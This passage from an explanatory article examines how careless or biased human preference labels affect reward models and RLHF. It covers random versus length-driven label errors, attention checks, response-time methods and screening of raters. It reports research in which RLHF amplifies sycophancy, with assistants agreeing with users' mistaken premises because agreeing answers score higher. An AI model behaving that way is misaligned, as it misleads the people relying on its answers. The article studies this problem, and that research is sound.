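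Below 30% wrong labels, each 10-percentage-point increase in errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half the time. If all the errors came from random tapping, 45% wrong labels would mean that nine in ten raters weren't reading.

Newer experiments also find that training tolerates a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some labels with random ones, then trained reward models on the result. The labels recorded which answer was better and by how much. On RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores about 50%, the average score fell as follows.

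| Share of labels replaced | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

The reward model's accuracy fell more on subtle differences than on obvious ones, even though the label errors were random. With 75% of labels replaced, its score fell from 94.1% to 87.2% on ordinary chat questions and from 72.8% to 54.8% on deliberately tricky ones. These seem to be single training runs, and some results are erratic. For instance, the reasoning score was about ten points higher with 75% of labels replaced than with 50%.

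Large datasets also help offset noisy labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The results still followed the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out, as the formula for random error implies.

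In *PaTaRM* (2025), a new type of reward model reached a higher peak score with 10% to 20% of its labels reversed than with clean labels, which suggests that a little noise can even help a model. The paper attributes this to the noise stopping the model from relying on superficial patterns. The standard Bradley-Terry model in the same experiment fell to chance when half the labels were reversed, as any method that learns only from the labels should.

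Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found signs that noise has the opposite effect on superficial patterns. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic, with up to half of the labels reversed at random. The correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of them reversed. The two figures use different correlation measures, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A model that learns nothing from its labels also gives most answers similar scores, so a slight tendency to score longer answers higher may be all that determines their ranking.

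Wu's main result is that the usual accuracy test misses most of the damage from random error. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random error mostly doesn't change that. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. For small gaps, the formula for random error predicts halving at 25%, between these two figures.

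Smaller gaps between scores can still matter when a company combines its reward model with other reward signals, because the model's score then has less influence unless someone rescales it. Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. When half the labels were reversed, the model's choices were no better than random, but the chosen answer's score kept rising as the model had more answers to choose from. This would happen with any scoring method, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of four. A company that watched only its reward model's scores would therefore see what looked like steady improvement.

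### Errors that lean one way

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise and found that they did similar harm at the same error rate. None of the three favoured a surface cue, so this finding doesn't show that cue-driven errors do as little harm.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons, either at random or based on length to favour shorter answers. They then trained a model on the data with DPO. The table shows how often the model ranked test pairs correctly.

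| Labels reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of the labels by length did more damage than reversing 40% at random. A method designed to withstand noisy labels started with a higher accuracy, but it fell to 44.9%, worse than guessing, when 40% of the labels were reversed by length. Oddly, reversing 10% did more harm than reversing 20% or 30%, so the individual figures are probably not very reliable, but the difference between the two columns is still large enough to take seriously. The bias in this experiment favors shorter answers, whereas people usually prefer longer ones, but we would see the same bias if people on phones chose short answers to avoid scrolling.

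Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences or the 30% with the smallest, to test whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled. The reward model lost nearly all it had learned when the close pairs were reversed, but stayed largely intact when the clear pairs were. The smaller model disagreed with its clean version on 40% of test pairs after the close pairs were reversed, compared with 23% for the clear pairs.

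Two of Gao and colleagues' three kinds of noise also fell mostly on close pairs, but did no more harm than errors spread evenly. This is probably because their noisy labels were still more often right than wrong on any given close pair, so the errors could average out. Wu reversed the label on every close pair in the chosen group, so there were no correct labels on those pairs to offset the errors. Careless raters who tap at random would produce noise like Gao and colleagues', while those who follow a misleading cue could produce errors closer to Wu's.

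Human labels can also be wrong more than half the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and found that 60% of the labels in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the task's true reward. Random tapping would be wrong about half the time, so unless the datasets were very small, something else must have pulled people towards the worse attempts. Perhaps they judged by how smooth the movement looked, or valued something that the reward left out.

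### How training amplifies a learned cue

A reward model's small error can become a large one in the assistant, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens for flattery and excessive agreement. In the ideal case, training changes the odds of one answer over another like this:

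new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

Here β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, as opposed to keeping the assistant close to its original behaviour.

Suppose that before training, the assistant writes the better and the worse painkiller answer equally often, and that β is 10, a value chosen for illustration. If all the labels are attentive, the score gap is 0.41 and the trained assistant writes the better answer 98% of the time. With 40% random labels it does so 92% of the time, so random error has little effect. With 40% cue-driven labels it writes the better answer only 31% of the time, even though raters favoured the worse answer by just 52% to 48%.

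This amplification happens only if answers with the cue are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. The assistant must also already write both kinds of answer fairly often. If it almost never writes the worse one, moderate training pressure has little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write increasing numbers of answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

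Ferrara and colleagues deliberately biased labels to see how far the bias would spread. They signed each answer with a first name and simulated 60 raters, most of whom favoured answers signed with a woman's name. When two answers were equally good, these raters chose the one with a woman's name about 70% of the time. The model signed with women's names half the time before DPO training and 96% afterwards.

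They also trained models on real labels from 227 people, who picked the longer answer about 73% of the time when the lengths differed substantially. Training lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens from an average of 289, and a larger model's by 68 tokens from an average of 310. Some of the added length may be an improvement. These people favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as longer answers, but training hardly changed how often the models used it. The strength of a preference in the labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much training will change the assistant.

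*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and others in which training also greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that some of this amplification happens earlier, when the reward model exaggerates small patterns in its data.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that agreement will be a bigger problem when the person who asked the question judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the question. They haven't tested this, but in-app comparisons do have the asker judge the answers. If the person on the bus already believes that the two painkillers are safe together, an answer that says so will look correct at a glance. A paid rater might hold the same belief, but doesn't have the same stake in the question.

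### When careless labels cluster in certain topics

An acceptable average error rate can hide a serious problem in one topic. Suppose that 20% of a company's labels concern health, and that 40% of those are cue-driven because many come from people on phones. In other topics, 5% of labels are cue-driven. If the better answer in every pair is shorter and hard to recognise, as in the painkiller example, the results look like this.

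| Topic | Share of labels | Cue-driven | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| Everything else | 80% | 5% | 58.5% |
| Overall | 100% | 12% | 56.4% |

The worse answer wins on health questions, even though only 12% of all labels are cue-driven, far below the third needed to reverse the overall order. Someone who checked the whole dataset would see the better answer winning 56.4% of the time, not far from the 60% that attentive raters would give it.

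This composition effect is an inference from health being the most common subject on phones. The figures in the table are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how careless labels are distributed across topics. But errors do seem to vary with the prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about answers to complex or ambiguous prompts. An answer about combining two drugs is probably harder to judge than a birthday message, so some topics could have worse labels even if everyone read with equal care.

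The effect on the assistant depends on how the reward model generalises. A reward model's input includes the question as well as the answer, so it could learn to reward length more in health answers than elsewhere, and the errors would then be limited to health. Meta's models of user reactions learned to predict a thumbs-up from the type of request alone, which shows that such models can learn differences between topics.

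Alternatively, the reward model might learn a single value for length from all its labels. The careful labels on other topics would then partly offset the careless ones on health, and in this example the better health answer would score higher. But the model would also slightly prefer padded answers on other topics. A company could find out which happens by planting cue-driven errors only in the health questions of a clean dataset and testing the reward model separately on health and on everything else.

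## Attention checks and what they miss

Companies usually look for careless raters with planted attention checks. These checks are good at catching people who read nothing, but much worse at catching someone who reads two lines of each answer and picks the longer one. They also remove some people who were trying to rate carefully.

### Four kinds of check

The best-known kind of attention check hides an instruction inside an ordinary-looking question. In *Instructional manipulation checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) gave students what looked like a question about sports, but the accompanying text told them to ignore it and write "I read the instructions" on the page. Such items tend to be long, and Kung et al. (2018) describe the cue as buried in a lengthy instruction. In Oppenheimer's later studies, people took about 25 seconds on average to complete one, a third of the median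 phone session of 74 seconds, so this kind of check would suit a phone badly.

A directed response is shorter and more open. Rettig and Blom (2024) give the example "If you read this, check 'completely disagree'". AI researchers use the same idea. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on AI-written conversations about violence against women and girls, raters saw an on-screen instruction to tick the box beside a particular line of the conversation. Raters who failed more than two of these checks could be excluded from the analysis.

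Surveys also include impossible claims, such as "I was born on 30 February". Anyone who agrees probably isn't reading, though a few people may be joking. The closest equivalent in AI rating would be an answer with an absurd statement that raters would have to mark as false.

The attention check most like normal AI rating is a comparison with an obvious winner. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Community Alignment, a dataset of preference labels that Meta collected in 2025. The user requests an essay for a high-school science project, and only one of the four responses is an essay. The others are a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a version for raters who score one answer at a time, which includes deliberately bad answers that should get low marks.

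### How many people fail

Failure rates depend heavily on the check and on how much people care. Oppenheimer and colleagues gave their check on paper to three groups of students. Among those considering a psychology degree, 17.5% failed. Among those with no such plans, 28.7% failed when unsupervised and 14.0% when supervised. In a later study run on computers, 46% of 213 people failed.

*Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) uses nine survey datasets that still include inattentive people's responses, which researchers usually delete before publishing. In one personality survey, only 6 of 308 people (2%) counted as inattentive. In a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, 636 of 853 people (75%) failed a single check. A rate that high probably reflects a confusing check as well as careless people.

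Using a phone makes little difference to how often people fail attention checks when the page is laid out for phones. In the Spanish experiment by Revilla and colleagues, failures were clearly more common only on phones that showed the computer layout. Nobody seems to have published failure rates by device for attention checks given to people rating AI responses.

### What a failure shows

People who fail a check seem to miss other things too. Oppenheimer and colleagues asked the 213 people in their computer study how much they would pay for a soda on a hot beach. Some read that it came from a fancy resort and others that it came from a run-down grocery store. People who passed the check offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Among those who failed, the offers did not differ significantly, presumably because many hadn't noticed the few words that differed. Offers from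 this group also varied so much that the effect disappeared in the full sample. However, a direct test of whether the two groups reacted differently was not significant, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

The researchers then made a new group of 144 people retry the check until they passed. Fifty failed at first, of whom 35 passed on the second attempt and one needed five. Afterwards these people also offered more for the resort's soda, $3.23 compared with $2.13. So failing the check seems to show that someone wasn't reading carefully at that moment, not that they can't or never do. A company could use the same method to slow down paid raters, but someone about to get off a bus would probably close the app.

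Checks can also change the behaviour they measure in other ways. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues note in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* that people pay more attention and reason more systematically after a hidden-instruction check. But seeing the check first did not weaken well-known effects of question context on people's answers. If checks make raters more careful for a while, a company that tests only some of its raters will overestimate how careful the rest are.

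### What a pass shows

Passing an attention check shows that a rater read one item well enough to answer it, but not that they read the next pair of responses or judged it well.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a project in which people labelled German TikTok comments about immigration. About one in ten items in the qualification test was an attention check. One annotator passed the checks but barely agreed with the others about which comments were negative, averaging 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers excluded this person and another who had failed the checks. The low agreement might have meant carelessness, a misunderstanding or an unusual view of what counts as negative, and the checks couldn't show which.

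Different checks also catch different people. Of the 853 respondents to the misinformation survey, 636, 236, 172 and 68 failed its four checks respectively. At least one check was failed by 686 people (80%), but only 28 (3%) failed all four, so the share counted as inattentive depends heavily on the rule. In a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 161 people failed one check and 140 failed another, but only 53 failed both. Using only the second check would have missed two thirds of the people who failed the first.

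#### Obvious winners compared with instructions

Comparisons with an obvious winner resemble the real task, so they should predict the quality of AI ratings better than directed responses, which tell people what to choose. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 people on the survey platform Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of AI answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For 45 people, the checks were pairs with an obvious winner. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular response.

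| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if passed | If failed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious winner | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The accuracy gap between people who passed and people who failed was 11 percentage points for checks with obvious winners and 7 for checks with instructions. This supports the idea, but with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. People who failed still chose the better answer more than 80% of the time, so a company that threw out all their labels would lose about four correct ones for every wrong one it removed. The seven pairs were fairly clear-cut, though, and harder pairs might separate the groups more.

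Careful raters could also miss the added instructions. In one pair, the user wanted to use social media to make an ex feel bad. The last line of the question told raters to select Response 2, which explained how to do it, although their task was to choose the safer answer. Someone who read both answers carefully but skimmed the end of the question would fail the check.

Choosing pairs with an obvious winner is not simple either. Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model to find pairs where the model was almost certain which answer people would prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. But if the model has learned to overvalue length, some of the winners it picks may simply be longer, and the check would favor raters who judge by length. Liu and colleagues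 suggest that experts review the selected pairs, which should help.

#### Raters who do just enough

Raters who know about the checks can also adapt to them. Suppose a company pays a bonus to anyone who does well enough on the checks. If a rater's effort never changed, the chance of a wrong decision about the bonus would fall exponentially as checks were added. But when there are many checks, a rater who works slightly harder than necessary is almost sure to pass, and so can ease off until their effort is only just sufficient.

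In Liu and colleagues' model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Going from 10 checks to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about four and a half. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred checks. They also want the checks to look like ordinary pairs, since a rater who can spot the checks can read only those.

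#### Cue-driven raters

Most importantly, attention checks can miss raters who follow surface cues. A rater can tell an essay from a recipe by glancing at the opening words, so someone who always picks the longest relevant answer would pass the Community Alignment check every time. Their labels would train the reward model to favour longer answers. A better test might pair a short, correct answer with a long, well-formatted one that contains an obvious mistake.

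Attention checks also can't detect raters who read both answers but have no settled preference between them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest this is likely when each answer has both strengths and weaknesses.

### Quality control in Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues describe their quality control in unusual detail. They hired people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, paid them $28 to $90 an hour, and told them to follow their own opinions when choosing among four answers. The final dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people.

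Every rater began with ten training tasks, each a conversation of several turns. Attention checks made up 9.4% of all the training tasks, and the team removed anyone who failed two or more. It organised raters into groups of about 500 and didn't let a group start the main work until it had passed at least 85% of its checks.

These rules could let many careless raters through. If each rater did ten tasks and 9.4% of tasks were checks, the average rater saw just under one check, so most would have had little chance to fail twice. The threshold for groups is also lenient, because someone choosing at random between four answers passes a quarter of the time. If everyone else always passed, a group could still reach 85% with a fifth of its members tapping at random (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85).

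Besides using attention checks, the team had raters explain their choices in writing. During training, raters had to explain every choice, and reviewers graded the explanations from more than 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. At least 85% of a group's explanations had to be of medium or high quality. In the main phase, the team required explanations for 28% of the labels. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or seemed to be using AI. Altogether, it removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks.

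Asking raters to write reasons is probably a better test of whether they read the answers than asking them to choose between an essay and a recipe, because they have to find something to say about the answer. But writing takes time and a keyboard, and an app can hardly demand a paragraph from someone on a bus. Even planted comparisons are awkward in an app, because a recipe offered as one of two answers to a user who asks about painkillers would look like a malfunction. Most users also make too few comparisons to test their attention, as the voting in Scale AI's chat app shows.

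*Play Favorites* reports average accuracy of over 97% on attention checks in its final dataset. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had already removed raters who repeatedly failed the checks and had others redo their work. The figure does not measure how accurate the remaining labels are.

### How many honest raters a check removes

Even attentive people sometimes misread an instruction or tap the wrong button. Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters are honest and 100 tap at random. Assume also that on a check with two answers, honest raters fail 5% of the time and random tappers 50%. The table shows what happens under three rules if the checks are independent.

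| Rule for removal | Honest raters removed | Random tappers removed | Random tappers among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single check | 45 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Fails both of two checks | 2 | 25 | 7.7% |
| Fails at least two of four checks | 13 | 69 | 3.4% |

With a single check, nearly half of the people removed are honest, and half of the random tappers stay. Four checks with one mistake forgiven work better on both counts but take more of every rater's time. The share of removed raters who are honest also rises when random tapping is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters tap at random, the single check removes 49 honest people and 10 random tappers, so more than four in five of those removed are honest.

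A poor layout makes this worse for people on phones. In the experiment by Revilla and colleagues, the failure rate was about 7 percentage points higher on phones with the computer layout than on computers. If those extra failures came from people who were trying, a strict rule would remove about 70 more honest people from every 1,000 phone users, and the company might wrongly conclude that phone users are careless.

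#### Who is left

There are good reasons to remove careless respondents. Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues point out in *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* that such respondents add noise, which weakens correlations and makes real effects harder to find. But an earlier paper by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), found that passing attention checks is related to politically relevant characteristics, so a survey that drops everyone who fails may no longer represent its target population.

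Oppenheimer and colleagues found no reliable difference in failure rates by age or gender, though their participants all came from one university. Participants who failed scored lower on a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. Some of this difference may not be real, because they also answered that questionnaire less consistently.

If the difference is real, it could affect AI ratings. People who dislike reading long texts may be more likely both to fail checks and to prefer short answers. Removing them would leave the reward model with labels from people who enjoy reading, which might strengthen its bias toward long answers. This is a guess, but a company could test it by comparing the answer lengths preferred in its data before and after removing raters who fail.

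Requiring written reasons can also exclude people. Raters for Community Alignment had to write theirs in English so that reviewers could assess them, even when the conversations were in Hindi or Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues think this requirement may have made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries. People over 55 also struggled with the rating software, and some needed help by video call. A simple quality rule could easily treat their incomplete work as careless, even though it had little to do with attention.

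### Finding careless people without checks

Some researchers try to detect inattention from the answers themselves, which avoids asking extra questions. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis tested several methods that don't need examples of people known to be careless. The most consistent one learns which answers tend to go together, then calculates how likely each person's full set of answers is.

One method estimates the probability of each person's combination of answers, ranks people by that probability, and treats the least likely as suspicious. In an example with invented data on teenagers, a tall, heavy boy aged 15 to 17 who attends high school gets a probability of about 0.055. A short, heavy girl aged 12 to 14 who attends high school gets about 0.0043, roughly a thirteenth as much, because several of her answers rarely occur together. Another method compresses everyone's answers and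 tries to reconstruct them, on the theory that careless answers follow no pattern and are hard to reconstruct.

The researchers scored the methods by how often a randomly chosen inattentive person looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen attentive one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The method based on likely combinations scored between 0.52 and 0.88, depending on the survey and the check.

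Even the top score is less useful than it sounds. It comes from the personality survey with only 6 inattentive people. Only 3 of them were among the ten people the method ranked as most suspicious, and the other seven had passed their checks. The method did better on a survey of political attitudes in California, where all of the 100 people it ranked as most suspicious had failed their checks, but so had more than a third of the whole sample.

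Some of the low scores may be due to flaws in the checks, since the researchers used failed checks to identify inattentive respondents. In the misinformation survey, the same method scored 0.52 against one check and 0.67 against another. Its true accuracy could be higher or lower than these scores indicate.

Careless respondents tended to be easier to detect in surveys with overlapping questions, where attentive people's answers are consistent. A paid rater who scores hundreds of answers for accuracy, tone and helpfulness might leave enough of a pattern to check, but a phone user who makes one choice between two answers about painkillers does not. These methods also rely on inconsistency, so they can miss someone who always picks the longer answer. If most raters favour longer answers, a careful person who often prefers the shorter one might even look more suspicious.

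Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis argue that minority views are usually internally consistent, which protects the people who hold them. They still advise having a person review flagged cases rather than removing anyone automatically. Other methods, which use response times or repeated items, have their own problems.

### Raters who use AI or choose at random

Some paid raters have AI do the judging for them. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One showed him a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that people used AI "all the time" and that many of the thousands of contractors had been caught. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that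 its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Attention checks are unlikely to catch contractors who use AI to rate answers, because AI systems can now pass the checks that surveys use. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers of contractors' work must not use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern and not to tell contractors what gave them away. These signs are mostly in written comments, so a contractor who asked a chatbot which answer was better and clicked on it would leave much less evidence.

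Cox also spoke to a contractor who had rated answers for several AI companies and admitted to paying "zero attention" and choosing at random, or deliberately choosing the worst answer. Sabotage does more damage than random choice, because a rater who can recognise the worse answer and picks it on purpose is nearly always wrong. One anonymous person's account can't show how common either habit is.

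Nothing connects these cases to phones. The contractors were doing paid work, much of it probably at a computer, and their reasons for cutting corners included boredom and resentment. Someone rating answers on a phone during a bus ride has little reason to ask another chatbot which of two to choose, because tapping either one is quicker.

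## Reading time, response time and repeated comparisons

Companies can also look for careless ratings without planting special items. They can time people's choices, log how far they scroll, or ask the same question again. A very short time can show that someone didn't read two long answers, but a long time doesn't prove they read them. None of these methods reliably catches a rater who always picks the longer answer.

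### How much a rater could have read

In a 2019 research review, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At the average speed, two 350-word answers about painkillers take nearly three minutes to read. If the person on the bus chooses after 15 seconds, they have had time to read about 60 words, less than a tenth of the text. In a median phone session of 74 seconds, they could read about 290 words.

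Any minimum response time has to depend on the length of the answers. Two greetings take only a few seconds to read. If a company rejected every choice made in under 15 seconds, it would throw out careful choices between greetings and still accept a 20-second choice that required reading 700 words.

Skimming makes it harder to set a minimum time, because people often don't need to read everything. Suppose the maximum dose appears 250 words into each painkiller answer. Someone who reads both from the top needs about two minutes to reach the second dose. Someone who scans for numbers might find both in ten seconds, and would know more about the difference that matters than someone who spent a minute on the first answer alone. But they might miss a warning about kidney disease. A time too short for reading every word is therefore good evidence that the person skipped some of the text, but weaker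 evidence that they chose badly.

Chat assistants usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so the measured reading time depends on when the app starts timing. Suppose both answers take 20 seconds to appear and the app starts timing once they are complete. Someone who taps 15 seconds later has had 35 seconds to read, enough for about 140 words. If the app instead starts timing when the user sends the question, the measured time includes seconds when there was almost nothing to read.

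Long times are even harder to interpret. The person on the bus might open the comparison, talk to a friend for three minutes and then tap the first answer. An app can usually detect when someone locks the phone or switches to another app, and can subtract that time, but it can't easily detect when the phone is lying on a table with its screen on.

### Two reasons for a quick choice

Even an accurate response time is ambiguous, because people choose quickly both when one answer is obviously better and when they haven't read either. Discarding quick choices removes some of the clearest preferences from the data, but treating them as confident gives careless taps more influence.

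The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain how people retrieve memories, helps to separate the two cases. It assumes that a person gradually collects noisy evidence about two options and chooses one when the running total reaches that option's threshold. The total fluctuates, but on average it drifts towards the better option, and it drifts faster when the difference between the options is larger. Someone in a hurry sets a low threshold and so chooses on less evidence.

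In the simplest version, with the noise set to 1, the model gives these two formulas:

P(picks the better answer) = σ(2av)

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here v is the drift speed, a is the distance from the starting point to either threshold, and the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The table shows invented cases, with time in arbitrary units.

| Rater and answers | Drift (v) | Threshold (a) | Average time | Picks the better answer |
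|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, small quality gap | 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 | 88% |
| Careful, large quality gap | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| Hurried, small quality gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Hurried, large quality gap | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Reads nothing | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

Three of these raters take about the same time, but one is almost always right, one is right about three quarters of the time, and one is guessing. A rater who favors longer answers could take just as much time. If the better answer is shorter, this rater's evidence drifts toward the worse one. With a drift of −0.5 and a threshold of 1, they would take 0.92 units of time and pick the better answer only 27% of the time.

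The first formula is also the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2av. If a rater halves their threshold, the gap that fits their choices also halves, even though the answers haven't changed. This kind of hurry therefore affects a reward model much as random error does, by shrinking the differences between scores.

Researchers can tell a low threshold from a fast drift by looking at accuracy as well as time, but they need many choices from the same person on pairs where one answer is known to be better. Most users of Scale AI's chat app made three comparisons or fewer. Psychologists also mostly apply the model to decisions that take a second or two, whereas people comparing two long answers spend most of their time reading.

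### Training on the order of response times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, December 2025) assumes the first explanation for quick choices, that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. It uses response times to teach a reward model how much better one answer is than another, which an ordinary preference label doesn't record.

The method first groups comparisons whose response times should be comparable, typically all those from one rater, because eight seconds may be slow for one person and fast for another. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and uses only the ranks. Leaving a phone idle for an hour therefore has no more effect than leaving it idle for a minute, provided the comparison ranks last either way.

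The reward model then scores both answers in each comparison and subtracts the loser's score from the winner's. Training pushes it to give faster choices larger gaps, and to keep every gap above zero. For a rater who made one choice in 6 seconds and another in 20, the loss is

loss = −log[e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1)] − log[e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)]

where g₁ is the gap for the fast choice and g₂ is the gap for the slow one. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which the method places last in every ranking. The second term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the slow choice. If a rater made only one comparison, the whole loss would reduce to that term.

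If both gaps are 1, the loss is 1.18. It falls to 0.94 if the fast choice has a gap of 1.5 and the slow one 0.5, and rises to 1.67 if those gaps are swapped. Favoring a larger gap for the fast choice makes sense if that choice was easy. But if the rater took six seconds because the bus was arriving, the same loss trains the model to treat a tap made without reading as the person's stronger preference. Grouping by rater doesn't solve this, since the same person may read carefully at home and hardly at all on the bus.

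#### Simulated raters

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. Each run used 50 training comparisons, divided into five groups that differed in speed. The table shows how often the trained models ranked new pairs correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

| Simulated choices and times | Bradley-Terry, no times | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% |
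| Noisy choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |

With the times, the method matched the standard model using between 61% and 83% of the data. Shuffling the times made it roughly nine or ten percentage points worse than ignoring them, so a company would want to be fairly sure that its times are informative before training on them.

The drift-diffusion simulation gave every choice the same threshold, so simulated raters never settled for less evidence because they were in a hurry, and quick choices tended to be the clear ones. Even under these favourable conditions, the gain was only 1.4 points.

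#### Real raters

The method did poorly with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers and four people judged each pair. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test for reward models, a model trained without response times scored 52.6%. A model trained with them scored 47.2%, about the same as one trained with randomly ranked comparisons (47.7%). On held-out comparisons from MultiPref, the method did slightly better than the standard model, but random ranking helped just as much.

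In an appendix, the researchers report that response time was only a weak signal of the strength of a preference. They used agreement among the four raters as a stand-in for that strength. Its correlation with response time was −0.05 overall and typically −0.08 within a single rater's work. The theory predicts a negative correlation, but a correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Response time was much more closely related to the length of the answers, with a typical correlation of 0.47.

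The researchers suspect that the rating task obscured what response time could reveal about the preference. MultiPref's raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge several separate qualities and justify their choices, and the recorded time covers all of this. An in-app comparison needs only a tap, so its response time might be more informative. It might also be less informative, because app users are more likely than paid raters to be distracted, for example by watching for their bus stop.

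Carelessness may also have contributed. When the researchers ranked everyone's times together instead of grouping them, the model did worse on held-out MultiPref comparisons than it did with random rankings. One explanation they offer is that some consistently fast raters did poor work, and the method treated their fast answers as strong preferences.

Ranking by agreement among the four raters worked much better and raised the RewardBench 2 score to 55.6%. Agreement isn't available for an in-app comparison, though, because usually only one person sees the pair.

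### Whether slower raters are more accurate

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured time and accuracy on a task with known right answers. They asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The instructions described the figures as AI suggestions, but the researchers had written the figures themselves and put in the errors deliberately.

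People spent an average of 55 seconds on the figures they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. The total time a person took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). Removing the fastest workers in this experiment would hardly have improved the data.

The result changed somewhat when Beck and colleagues adjusted for people's age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, and for the experimental conditions. After the adjustment, people who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The two results are compatible if, for example, some groups work more slowly without being more accurate.

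Difficulty can also hide the benefit of effort. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required applying the definitions in the instructions. If people slow down on hard items and still get many wrong, longer times will go with more mistakes even when the extra time helps. The person on the bus may have the same problem with the painkiller answers, since they can't find out which maximum dose is right by reading for three more minutes.

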